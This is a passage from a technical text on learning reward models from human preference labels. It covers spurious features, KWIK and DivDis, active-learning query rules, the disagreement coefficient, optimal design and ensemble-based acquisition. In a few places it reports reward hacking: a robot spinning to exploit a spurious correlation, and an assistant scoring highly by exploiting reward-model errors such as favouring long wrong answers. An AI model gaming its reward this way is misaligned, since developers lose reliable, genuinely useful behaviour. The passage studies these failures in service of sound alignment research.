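The feeding task shows how such a reward arises. Nearly all the labelled movements approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions shrinks along with the distance. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference. Behind the head, this difference is negative and keeps falling as the spoon moves away from the mouth, so the reward keeps rising. Almost no test pairs included such a movement, so test accuracy stayed high.

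Giving the reward model more inputs could make the robot perform worse. Joint speeds did not affect the true reward for reaching, but they correlated slightly with it in the labelled data, and the robot exploited that correlation by spinning. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs. Leaving out a relevant input also hurt performance. In a version of the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the reward model, rather than the robot, needed that information.

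These were small networks that started from random weights, and a pretrained model might start with a better representation of what feeding someone involves. The labels were also more consistent than people's would be, but that makes it less likely that bad labels caused the failure.

Even when the reward is correct, inductive bias in the robot's own training can affect what it learns. In CoinRun, a video game described in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), the coin is always at the right end during training, and agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

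### Why a strong inductive bias can save labels

The counting argument in the previous section gave an impractical number of labels for a neural network because it treated every setting of the parameters as equally likely. Suppose instead that each candidate gets a share p of the total plausibility before any labels arrive. The same argument then guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that a candidate which fits all the labels misorders at most a share ε of comparisons once

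m ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million equally plausible candidates and the same 5% targets, this gives the 337 labels found before. A candidate that starts with a tenth of the total plausibility needs only 106. A reward for accuracy could be such a candidate if the base model already represents whether an answer is correct and training readily uses that representation.

Tien and colleagues saw something similar in the scratching task. Adding labels, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when they added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The network could in principle have computed this from its existing inputs, but it did not learn to do so in ordinary training.

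The formula's guarantee also holds for a bad candidate. A reward based only on length that starts with a tenth of the plausibility also needs only 106 labels, and the 5% of comparisons it may misorder can include all the long wrong answers. A good inductive bias and a bad one can therefore need the same number of labels and reach the same test accuracy.

### Noticing the ambiguity and asking

A system could instead detect that its labels leave an important question open. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) call this inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a list of research problems they drew up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The name comes from earlier work there. They illustrate the problem with a parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously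 well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so it has learned to measure brightness. They also report the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's recollection that a classifier in his laboratory identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

Taylor and colleagues expect a classifier to find simple boundaries, such as one based on brightness. They want a system that detects that its training data include no Soviet tank on a cloudy day and requests a label for one.

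Taylor and colleagues would like guarantees that after some point a system makes no significant mistakes at all, because they have in mind systems for which a single error could do serious harm. Low average error is not enough for this. A brightness classifier would make no mistakes on further photographs from the same two days, but it could fail on others. Even a method that guarantees the right answer 95% of the time falls short.

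They point to "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which has guarantees of this kind. A KWIK learner keeps a set of plausible candidates and gives an answer only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the label. On the dose question, the accuracy and length candidates disagree, so the learner would request a label. The framework limits the number of these requests, usually to a polynomial in the dimension of the candidate class.

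The guarantees depend on the right candidate being in the set. A learner whose candidates all concern brightness would request labels for photographs of middling brightness and locate its threshold precisely, without testing whether the labels depend on tanks. At the time, researchers also had efficient KWIK methods only for simple classes, such as short lists of candidates or linear rules with few features.

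Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, is designed to produce the missing alternatives. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, which make separate predictions but must all fit the labelled data. On a separate pool of unlabelled data, a penalty pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer helps as little as possible in predicting another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because two heads that always gave opposite answers would be using the same feature. After training, people label a few of the items on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

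The researchers tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled pool also contained birds against the other background. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose the better of the two raised that only to 36.0%. DivDis did better because it had a different candidate to choose, which the ordinary ensemble lacked. With four labels from the pool, DivDis beat two methods that used 128 labels for further training.

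DivDis did less well on a benchmark of celebrity faces where the misleading feature only partly predicted the label. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. The best rival reached 81.1% when developers could tune it using labels for the misleading feature, but only 40.6% without those labels.

These were image and text classifiers rather than reward models. A company could apply the same idea by training several reward heads on its twenty comparisons while also training them to make different predictions on unlabelled pairs of answers. But this would separate accuracy from length only if the two conflict in some of those unlabelled pairs. If the longer answer were always the more accurate one, a head that rewarded accuracy and a head that rewarded length would make the same predictions.

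## Why asking where candidates disagree can save labels

Random comparisons narrow the candidates more and more slowly, because the remaining candidates all agree on most comparisons. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can avoid those. The saving in labels is easiest to calculate when only one number is unknown.

Suppose people prefer the more detailed of two answers unless it is longer than the other by more than some cutoff. The cutoff is unknown but lies between 0 and 1,000 words, and each possible cutoff is a candidate. The length differences in the pool of unlabelled pairs are spread evenly over that range, so a candidate that is ten words off misorders 1% of the pairs. Suppose also that labellers make no mistakes.

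The cutoffs that fit the labels lie between the largest extra length people have accepted and the smallest they have rejected. If all cutoffs are equally plausible at first, n random labels leave an average gap of 2/(n + 2) of the range. Narrowing the average gap to ten words takes 198 labels. In bisection, the learner asks about the middle of the gap each time. It starts with a pair that differs by 500 words and, if people reject the longer answer, then asks about a pair that differs by 250. Each label halves the gap, so seven labels bring it below eight words.

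| Target gap, as a share ε of the range | Random labels needed, on average | Labels needed with bisection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 4 |
| 1% | 198 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 1,998 | 10 |

The number of random labels needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε, while bisection needs about log₂(1/ε) labels. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many random labels, but only three or four more labels with bisection.

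### Skipping questions with known answers

Bisection needs a middle, and a reward with many weights has no obvious one. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, proposed a rule that works for any class of candidates:

1. Draw an unlabelled item at random.
2. Check whether any two of the remaining candidates give different answers to it.
3. If they all agree, skip the item.
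4. If some disagree, ask a person for the label, remove the candidates that got it wrong, and start again.

The disagreement region is the set of items on which at least two remaining candidates disagree. Cohn and colleagues call it the region of uncertainty. On the circle of accuracy and length weights, three labels left a 45-degree arc of candidates. The drug dose pair falls in that arc's disagreement region, as do a quarter of all comparisons if they point in random directions.

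When the labels are correct, skipping an item on which all remaining candidates agree loses nothing, because the earlier labels already imply its answer. In the cutoff problem, a learner that draws 198 pairs and follows this rule requests about ten labels on average and ends with the same candidates as a learner that requests all 198. The right candidate is still in the version space, so any other remaining candidate can be wrong only inside the disagreement region, and the size of that region limits its error.

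This reasoning depends on labels containing no errors and the right candidate being in the class. Unlabelled items must also be easy to obtain, since the learner discards more and more of them as the region shrinks. In practice, the check in step 2 is the hardest requirement to meet. Cohn and colleagues point out that even for rectangles in a plane, the region can be hard to represent exactly. An approximation that is too large wastes some labels, while one that is too small can leave part of the region unexplored.

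They also describe a flawed shortcut for neural networks, which is to train one network and request labels for items it scores between 0.1 and 0.9. This measures the uncertainty of one candidate and leaves out the others that would fit the labels. In their example, the network had to learn a shape made of two separate parts, and the first random sample contained nothing from the part on the right. The trained network classified everything there as outside the shape, with high confidence. After ten rounds of questions, it still had not learned that part. Their alternative uses two networks to approximate Mitchell's most general and most specific boundaries, and chooses questions based on the differences between them. They report significant improvements on three test problems.

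### Query by committee

An item is in the disagreement region even if only one candidate in a million differs from the rest, and labelling such an item will probably eliminate almost no candidates. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) looks for items that split the candidates more evenly. It draws a committee at random from the version space and queries an item on which half the committee gives one answer and half gives the other. As the committee grows, the query comes closer to cutting the version space in half, which yields the maximum of one bit per label.

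Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analyse the smallest possible committee, which has two members, in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. For each item in a random stream, the learner draws two candidates from the version space and asks for a label only if they disagree. If a share p of the candidates gives one answer, the chance of a disagreement is 2p(1 − p). The learner therefore asks for a label half the time when an item splits the candidates evenly, but only about 2% of the time when the split is 99 to 1.

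The learner stops once the candidates have agreed on enough items in a row. For a 1% error target and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 900 agreements in a row after ten labels, and none of those items needs a label.

The stream of real items matters because the questions that give the most information do not always reduce the error. Freund and colleagues show this with two thresholds. Suppose people have one length cutoff for recipes and another for medical answers, and half the pairs are of each kind. A learner could halve the range of possible recipe cutoffs ten times. This would give ten bits, the maximum for ten questions, but no information about the medical cutoff, so a randomly chosen remaining candidate would still misorder about 17% of all pairs. Five questions on each kind also give ten bits, but reduce the error to about 1%. Query by committee corrects this imbalance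 automatically. Once the range of possible recipe cutoffs is narrow, few recipe pairs fall inside it, so most disagreements concern medical answers.

Drawing real items also avoids nonsensical questions. Freund and colleagues recount that when Baum and Lang had a program learn to read handwriting by asking about images it had constructed itself, many of the images contained no recognisable character.

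Their main theorem is that if the expected information per question stays above some fixed positive amount, the error falls exponentially with the number of labels. They prove that this happens for perceptrons, which answer yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum, as a linear reward does when it compares two items. Seung and colleagues had already calculated an exponential decline for perceptrons using an approximation from statistical physics, and their simulations agreed with it. With random questions, the error fell only in inverse proportion to the number of labels. But while there were few labels per weight, a committee of two did hardly better than random sampling.

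The proof assumes that the labels contain no errors, that the right candidate is drawn from a prior distribution the learner knows, and that the learner can sample candidates from the version space in proportion to that prior. Nobody can sample this way exactly for a large neural network, and ensembles are a rough substitute. Finding a question also takes longer as the committee improves, because the number of items to screen is inversely proportional to the error.

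### The disagreement coefficient

How many labels the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule saves depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the candidates improve. In *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, Hanneke (2007) introduced a number called the disagreement coefficient to analyse an algorithm that tolerates wrong labels. The coefficient also applies when labels are correct.

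B(r) is the set of candidates that differ from the right one on at most a share r of items, and D(r) is the share of items on which at least two members of B(r) disagree. In the later standard definition, given in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), the coefficient θ is the largest value of D(r)/r over all r above a chosen minimum, or 1 if that value is below 1. The minimum is usually the target error ε.

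In the cutoff problem, B(r) contains the cutoffs within a distance r of the right one on either side. These cutoffs disagree about pairs in a band of width 2r, so θ is 2. For example, the cutoffs that are each wrong on at most 1% of pairs disagree, as a group, on 2% of pairs.

For a finite class H with error-free labels, the counting argument for random labels leads to a bound for disagreement-based questions. Suppose every remaining candidate has an error of at most r. The disagreement region then covers at most a share θr of the items. A candidate with an error above r/2 makes all its mistakes inside that region, so it gets more than one in 2θ of the questions there wrong. About 2θ ln|H| random questions from the region, plus some for confidence, will probably remove every such candidate. The largest remaining error is now r/2, and the process repeats. After k rounds, where k is log₂(1/ε)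 rounded up, the error is below ε. The total is

labels ≤ k × 2θ × (ln|H| + ln(k/δ))

The first factor, k, is the number of times the error has to halve, and it replaces the 1/ε in the bound for random labels. The factor 2θ accounts for the disagreement region being larger than the error. The logarithm of the number of candidates is the same as before, and the last term keeps the total chance of failure over all rounds below δ.

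When candidates have three weights and comparisons are equally likely to point in any direction, θ is at most π. The table uses the earlier class of a million three-weight candidates and allows a 5% chance of failure.

| Target error | Bound for random labels | Bound for labels in the disagreement region |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 337 | 580 |
| 1% | 1,682 | 826 |
| 0.1% | 16,812 | 1,210 |

At a 5% target, the bound for chosen questions is higher, though a learner that follows the rule never needs more labels than one that labels every item it draws. The advantage of choosing questions grows as the target becomes stricter. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*, describe it as an exponential improvement when the coefficient is constant.

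For linear rules with d features and inputs spread evenly in all directions, the coefficient grows in proportion to √d, according to *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023). It cannot exceed 1/ε, because the disagreement region can't be larger than the whole pool. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) extends the coefficient to training penalties and proves a bound that also grows as √d. For the Bradley–Terry penalty with reward gaps of at most 2, the bound is about 15√d.

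With thirty features, the coefficient is about 13. Suppose instead that a reward model applies a weighted sum to 4,096 numbers from a language model's internal state. If comparisons pointed evenly in all directions, at least two of the candidates that misorder at most 1% of comparisons would disagree on about 96% of comparisons. The Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule would then skip almost no comparisons until the error was far below 1%. Real text features are much less evenly spread, so the true figure could be far lower. The problem also affects query by committee less, because two random candidates seldom disagree about a pair on which only a few candidates dissent. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule is sometimes suboptimal but performs surprisingly well in many cases for such a simple method.

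### Candidates that differ on a single input

In some classes no choice of questions helps. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 comparisons and one candidate gets them all right. For each comparison, another candidate gets only that one wrong. Each label then removes exactly one wrong candidate, so confirming the right one takes all 10,000 labels. If questions could split the 10,001 candidates evenly, 14 would be enough. The disagreement coefficient is also 10,000, because each wrong candidate errs on only one comparison in 10,000, but together they produce disagreement about every comparison.

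A developer who accepts a 1% error rate can ignore this, since all the candidates already meet that target. The variants matter when one particular mistake would be serious, or when a developer optimises against the reward, because optimisation favours the one answer that the reward overrates. A class of all computer programs contains many such variants, because a program can always include an exception for one input. Large neural networks can probably represent them too. The learner could treat exceptions as less plausible because they take longer to describe, but this doesn't guarantee that the right reward has none. *Activized Learning* notes more generally that for many problems, choosing questions instead of asking random ones doesn't reduce the best achievable worst-case number of labels.

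Learning is sometimes exponentially faster when the learner instead proposes a candidate and asks for a counterexample, according to work by Beygelzimer and colleagues (2016) that Taylor and colleagues cite. In the class with 10,000 variants, the learner could propose the candidate without any exception, and a reply that no counterexample exists would confirm it at once. However, somebody might have to check all 10,000 comparisons before giving that reply.

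These results depend heavily on the choice of class. A class general enough to contain what people want tends to be hard to split. Imagine a system with four candidates: cancer is good, cancer is bad, years of healthy life are good, and years of healthy life are bad. The first query is whether removing a tumour is good, and a yes eliminates "cancer is good" and "years of healthy life are bad". The second is whether killing everyone is good. That would end cancer, so a no eliminates "cancer is bad" and leaves only "years of healthy life are good". A useful class would need vastly more candidates and still have to split this easily, and nobody has shown how to build one for human values.

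If such a class contained the right candidate and the labels were correct, the system would either find it or be able to report that several candidates remained. In the example with four candidates, "years of healthy life are good" is selected because the labels have ruled out the other three. But most people also care about things that no candidate in the class includes.

### When the right candidate is missing or the comparisons change

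Leaving out the right candidate does more damage under disagreement-based querying than under random sampling. Suppose people also care about politeness, but all the candidates score only accuracy and length. Two answers are equally long, and the more accurate one is rude. If every remaining candidate rewards accuracy, they all score the rude answer higher, so the learner skips this pair and others like it, however often people would choose the polite answer. Random sampling would sometimes include such a pair, and a label favouring the polite answer would contradict every remaining candidate. Adding an occasional random question to the chosen ones could therefore reveal the problem.

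The bounds also measure the disagreement region and the error on the pool from which the learner draws its questions. Suppose the more accurate answer in every pair in that pool is also the longer one, as in the company's twenty comparisons. A committee of one reward for accuracy and one for length would agree 900 times in a row, and the learner would stop. The error guarantee would hold for that pool, but not for the long wrong answers that reinforcement learning could then produce.

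Taylor and colleagues make the same objection to active learning in general. They note that its guarantees usually assume either a very simple class or test cases drawn from a distribution the learner can sample during training, and consider both assumptions far too strong for general use. In their tank example, the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learned about the classifier. Spammers already change their messages in response to filters.

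Taylor and colleagues suggest that an active learner could create the missing example, such as a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, or find one in a large unlabelled collection. For text, a developer could have a language model rewrite answers so that the accurate one is shorter, much as the researchers in the legal study reversed the lengths of their documents. But the developer or the system has to suspect that length matters. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem with Bayesian classifiers. A classifier with a variable for how much brightness matters could become uncertain about a tank in unusual light, but giving a classifier the right variables is difficult in practice.

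### Optimal design for noisy preferences

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes prefer the worse item, so a single label cannot safely eliminate a candidate. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, deals with noisy answers by dividing a budget of labels among the available pairs to make the estimated weights as precise as possible.

Let z be the difference between the features of the two items in a pair, w the true weights and p the chance that people prefer the first item. The reward gap between the items is w · z. One label on the pair adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to a matrix M, which measures how much information the labels give about w. The variance of the estimated reward gap for any pair is then roughly zᵀM⁻¹z.

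The factor p(1 − p) is largest when people are evenly divided. A near tie can therefore be informative if the two items differ in offsetting ways, such as when one is more accurate and the other more concise. But the two equally good boiler answers had identical features, so z was zero and a label on them added nothing to M.

D-optimal design chooses pairs to maximise the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance over all pairs. Zhao and Jun argue that both can spend labels on the wrong pairs when the aim is to predict which item people prefer. If the plausible reward gaps for a pair run from 2 to 6, the interval is wide, but every value in it favours the same item, so the order is known. An interval from −0.5 to 1 is narrower but includes zero, so either item could be the preferred one.

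They therefore divide the variance by the square of the true reward gap and choose the allocation that minimizes the largest ratio. This minimum, ρ*, measures how hard a particular set of pairs is. Earlier guarantees for active preference learning covered only the worst case, with error rates typically of order d/√T after T labels.

The true gaps are unknown at the start, so the algorithm begins with a G-optimal warm-up and then works in rounds. In each round it collects labels to refine its estimates for the unsettled pairs, and it drops the pairs whose estimated gap is clearly different from zero. Once no unsettled pairs remain, it asks again about every pair it queried in the rounds and fits the final reward model to the new labels alone, because the confidence formula holds only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the answers used in the fit.

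Zhao and Jun prove that this method puts every pair in the right order with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of labels depends on ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus the labels used in the warm-up and some further terms. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels for any method that gives the same guarantee. ρ* is at most about 1.2 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound if no reward gap exceeds 2, and at most 19 times that quantity if no gap exceeds 5.

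The near-optimality covers only that leading term, and the other terms can be very large. One of the researchers' tests used 100 pairs with 15 features. Allowing a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives a warm-up of more than six million labels for this problem, so the test used a practical version with a warm-up of 75 labels.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that labels follow the model, that no pair is an exact tie, and that the learner is given a lower limit on how strongly choices respond to the reward gap. It covers only the pairs in the pool.

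Zhao and Jun's second, simpler method subtracts the size of each pair's estimated reward gap from the uncertainty about that gap, then selects the pair with the largest result for labelling. They compare it with a G-optimal rule on a problem in which each of d pairs tests a separate feature. All the reward gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small number g. The G-optimal rule spreads its labels almost evenly until the hardest pair is settled, so the total number of labels grows as d/g². The new rule stops selecting the easy pairs once they are settled, so its total grows as d + 1/g². For 15 features and a gap of 0.1, these expressions come to 1,500 and 115, ignoring constants and logarithms.

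The pair with the small gap accounts for 100 of that 115, and a mistake on it loses a tenth as much reward as a mistake on any other pair. Whether this is a good use of labels depends on the purpose. Zhao and Jun want the right order for every pair because a reward model should also distinguish between second- and third-best answers. A developer who only wants to avoid bad answers might prefer to leave near ties unsettled. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the assistant trained with it.

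An experiment tested the simpler method on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. It kept a small Gemma model fixed, trained only a linear reward on the model's internal state, and queried 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random sampling and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early on and then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which asks about the pairs with the smallest estimated gap, started slowly but eventually came close to the simpler method's accuracy.

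The researchers also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen answers, and the results favoured the new method over all five alternatives at each of three label budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. These tests used existing data with one fixed label per pair, so they could not reproduce the repeated, independent labels that the theory assumes.

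The practical version of the guaranteed algorithm was tested only on synthetic data, the 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs were easy, and the 40 hard ones had reward gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09. At a gap of 0.045, people prefer the better item only 51.1% of the time, so a majority vote on such a pair alone would need more than 5,000 labels to be right with 95% probability. The algorithm can use fewer labels because the hard pairs share most of their features.

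Zhao and Jun's algorithm settled more pairs than any of the five alternatives at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the others because it kept selecting the hard pairs, whose labels gave little information about the features that mattered for the easy ones. But Zhao and Jun designed the pool to have this structure. They also counted a pair as settled when its estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty, which is close to what their algorithm is designed to achieve. They did not report how many of the settled pairs were in the right order.

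## How ensembles measure disagreement and choose the next question

Query by committee needs candidates drawn from the version space, but nobody can list or even describe that set for a large neural network. Even a Gaussian distribution over the parameters, one of the simplest descriptions, requires a table of how each parameter varies with every other. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that table would have 64 billion billion entries. Developers instead train a few networks on the labels, called the members of an ensemble, and use the differences between their predictions to approximate the differences among all plausible candidates.

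### Building an ensemble

The usual method is to train several networks, often five, on the same labels with different random seeds. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much compute as one. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that different seeds were enough to produce diverse reward functions for simulated robots. In a language reward model, a new seed changes only the initial weights of the small final layer and the order of the training data, so all the networks start with the base model's representation of the text.

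Five members are also a small sample. If a tenth of the plausible candidates would reverse the order of a pair, there is a 59% chance that none of the five does.

Developers can also use the bootstrap, which trains each member on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. This takes as much computation as using separate seeds, and each member misses about 37% of the labels. Suppose that 19 of the company's twenty labels are consistent with rewarding either accuracy or length, and one is consistent only with accuracy. About 36% of members would never see that one label, and some of them might reward length. Members would then disagree about a question that the full set of labels had settled. That caution is reasonable if labels contain errors, but wasteful if they don't. Resampling also can't separate accuracy from length if the more accurate answer is longer in all twenty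 pairs, because it is then longer in every resample too.

To save compute, a developer can freeze one network, the backbone, and train several small output layers, or heads, on its internal state. This takes little more compute than a single model, but the heads can only combine features that the backbone already computes. Linear heads trained with weight decay also end up the same if they differ only in their seed, so the developer has to vary the labels or the training penalty too. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inserted into a frozen network, were more effective than linear heads against reward hacking. In reward hacking, an assistant gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

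Dropout needs only one network. It switches off random units both during training and when the network scores items, so repeated passes over the same item give different rewards. Shin and colleagues applied it to the last layer of their reward network. Zhou and Biyik cite studies in which dropout represented the plausible candidates poorly.

Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, also trains one network, but then tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in its parameter space. To find these directions, they train the network on a small starting set of labels, save its parameters at each step, and calculate the directions in which the saved parameters varied most. Each candidate then has the parameters

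θ = Az + θ*

where θ* is the trained network's parameters, A contains the 200 directions and z is a list of 200 numbers saying how far to move along each. The method keeps a Gaussian belief over z. After each label, it updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter, a method from signal processing that treats the Bradley–Terry curve as a straight line near the current estimate. To score a question, it draws 100 values of z, converts each into a full network and compares the networks' predictions.

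PreferenceEKF uses only the newest label for each update, whereas the ensemble in Zhou and Biyik's tests retrained every member on all the labels so far. PreferenceEKF ran about five times faster than a five-member ensemble and did at least as well with the same number of labels. It was over 40 times faster than a method that samples plausible settings of the last layer by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which needs a thousand or more steps after each label.

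Directions calculated from the saved parameters can miss some of the uncertainty. In the earlier two-feature example, training without weight decay never changed the difference between the weights on accuracy and length, so the calculated directions would leave that difference out. Every sampled candidate would then agree on whether a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. Random directions avoid this because they don't depend on the starting labels. In a test on one task, Zhou and Biyik found that enough random directions matched or beat the calculated ones.

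A Gaussian belief also has a single peak, so it can't represent one group of candidates that rewards accuracy and another that rewards length, with nothing plausible in between. Zhou and Biyik mostly used networks with just two hidden layers of 64 units, and they leave open whether the method would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

### The querying loop

With any of these ensembles, a developer can collect labels in rounds:

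1. People label some randomly chosen pairs.
2. The developer trains the ensemble on all the labels so far.
3. Each member predicts which item people would prefer in each pair from an unlabelled pool.
4. An acquisition rule, a formula for how useful a label would be, turns these predictions into a score for each pair.
5. People label the pair with the highest score, or a batch of high-scoring pairs.
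6. The developer returns to step 2, unless the labelling budget has run out.

A thousand recorded robot movements make 499,500 pairs, so Shin and colleagues score a random selection of pairs in parallel. They take short segments from existing recordings, so the robot doesn't have to perform a risky movement to ask a question. In one demonstration, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze, and a person wanted it to circle the maze counter-clockwise. No segment contained a full circuit, but comparing segments was enough for the robot to learn one.

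The loop picks the question that looks best for the next step. Planning the best sequence of questions would make better use of labels, but Bıyık and colleagues note that this is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

Zhou and Biyik stop after 60 questions. A developer could instead stop after a long run of agreements, as Freund and colleagues do. But five networks with the same base model may agree even when plausible candidate reward models still differ.

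A fixed pool contains only the pairs somebody has collected. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trains two language models to write new ones. The Leader answers a prompt, and the Follower sees that answer and writes an alternative. Training rewards the Follower when the ensemble disagrees about the pair. It rewards the Leader for answers on which the Follower can't cause much disagreement, so the Follower can't rely on a fixed weakness in the Leader's answers. Penalties keep both models close to their original versions.

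Formenti and colleagues are looking for pairs in which people clearly prefer one answer and the ensemble's average prediction favours the other. In small tests with simulated preferences, the trained models produced more pairs that had both high disagreement and a wrong prediction. (The researchers have not yet shown that people would label such pairs the way the simulation did.)

### Rules for scoring a question

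Let q be one member's predicted probability that people prefer item A to item B, and q̄ the average of q over all members. Let p be the share of members that rank A above B.

Shin and colleagues measure disagreement by the **vote split**, p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of members that rate one item above the other. It is largest when the members are evenly divided. Formenti and colleagues instead use the **variance of the predicted probabilities**, the average of (q − q̄)² over the members, where q is each member's predicted probability and q̄ is the mean of those probabilities.

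**Information gain** is the number of bits that a label is expected to provide about which member is right. It uses the entropy H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which measures uncertainty about a yes/no answer and is one bit when q is a half:

information gain = H(q̄) − average of H(q)

The first term is the total uncertainty about what a person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew which ensemble member was right, so it measures label noise. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves the epistemic uncertainty, which a label can reduce.

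**Volume removal** picks the question expected to remove the most total weight from the candidates. It uses the Bayesian update described earlier, which multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigns to the answer received, and it measures the loss before the weights are rescaled. Answer A has probability q̄ and removes a share 1 − q̄ of the weight, while answer B has probability 1 − q̄ and removes a share q̄, so the expected share removed is 2q̄(1 − q̄).

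The following table applies these rules to three ensembles with four members each.

| Members' predictions | Vote split | Variance | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 (all ties) | 0 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 bits | 0.5 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.2025 | 0.71 bits | 0.5 |

Counting votes can make an ensemble look uncertain about what people prefer when its members agree that two answers are nearly tied. Suppose two members predict a 0.49 probability that a person will prefer answer A and the other two predict 0.51. All four agree that people are almost evenly divided, as they would be over the two equally good boiler answers, but the vote split is at its maximum. If a person then prefers A, the combined weight of the two members that predicted this rises only from 50% to 51%. With predictions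 of 0.05 and 0.95, as might happen on the drug dose question, the same answer raises it to 95%.

The vote split is also coarse. With five members it can only be 0, 0.16 or 0.24, so thousands of pairs in a large pool may share the top score. A developer who picks among these at random could end up with mostly near ties.

Variance and information gain usually favour similar questions, but they treat extreme probabilities differently. If two members predict that a person will choose A with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, their variance is almost the same as for predictions of 0.001 and 0.1. The information gain is about seven times as large for the second pair, because a choice of A would be strong evidence against the member that gave it a probability of only 0.001. The vote split for the second pair is zero, since B is more likely under both members.

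Experiments do not settle which rule is best. Shin and colleagues report the best results when they chose questions by how an ensemble's votes split. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random sampling with all five ways of representing uncertainty.

Other rules look for good behaviour directly. Bıyık and colleagues describe one that picks two plausible reward functions that disagree strongly, finds the best movement under each, and asks a person to compare them. A **regret** rule picks two reward functions for which acting on the wrong one would lose a lot of reward. **Thompson sampling** draws reward functions at random in proportion to their plausibility and shows the best movement under each.

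Suppose the company has eight answers to a prompt, and its accuracy and length candidates both rank the same answer first. Thompson sampling then produces no question about those eight answers, even if the candidates order the other seven differently. Bıyık and colleagues say that regret and Thompson sampling need fewer labels when the goal is to find the best behaviour. But a reward model used in reinforcement learning also has to score mediocre answers correctly, because the assistant produces them early in training.

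### Questions that waste labels

Volume removal gives all three ensembles in the table the same score because it depends only on the average prediction. Two copies of the same answer always have an average prediction of 0.5, so they get the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues report that volume removal often presents people with very similar movements for this reason. Information gain avoids this problem because every member predicts 0.5 for identical items, so the learner would gain nothing from the reply. In earlier work that they describe, information gain also produced questions that people found easier to answer. Letting people reply "about equal" improved learning further when the learner used those replies.

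Batches waste labels in a different way. If the ensemble disagrees about whether a short correct answer beats a long wrong one, the 50 highest-scoring pairs may all be versions of the drug dose question. For the ensemble with predictions of 0.05 and 0.95, the first label provides 0.71 bits of information on average, but a second label on an equivalent pair provides only 0.17. A pair that split the members in an unrelated way would still have provided 0.71 bits.

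The usual remedy is to collect a larger set of high-scoring pairs and choose a varied batch from it. Bıyık and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- **Medoids** groups the pairs into as many clusters as there are places in the batch and takes the most central pair from each. A variant uses only pairs on the outer boundary of the set.
- **Successive elimination** finds the two pairs that are closest together, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until the batch is the right size. Bıyık and colleagues say this often learns the most per label among the simpler methods.
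- **A determinantal point process** is a probability distribution over batches that favours high scores and variety together. The learner takes approximately the most probable batch.

All of these methods need a measure of distance between questions. For text, a measure based on topic would treat questions about a drug dose, a tax deadline and a boiler setting as very different. But if labellers must choose between a short correct answer and a long wrong one each time, all three questions mostly test whether they value correctness over length.

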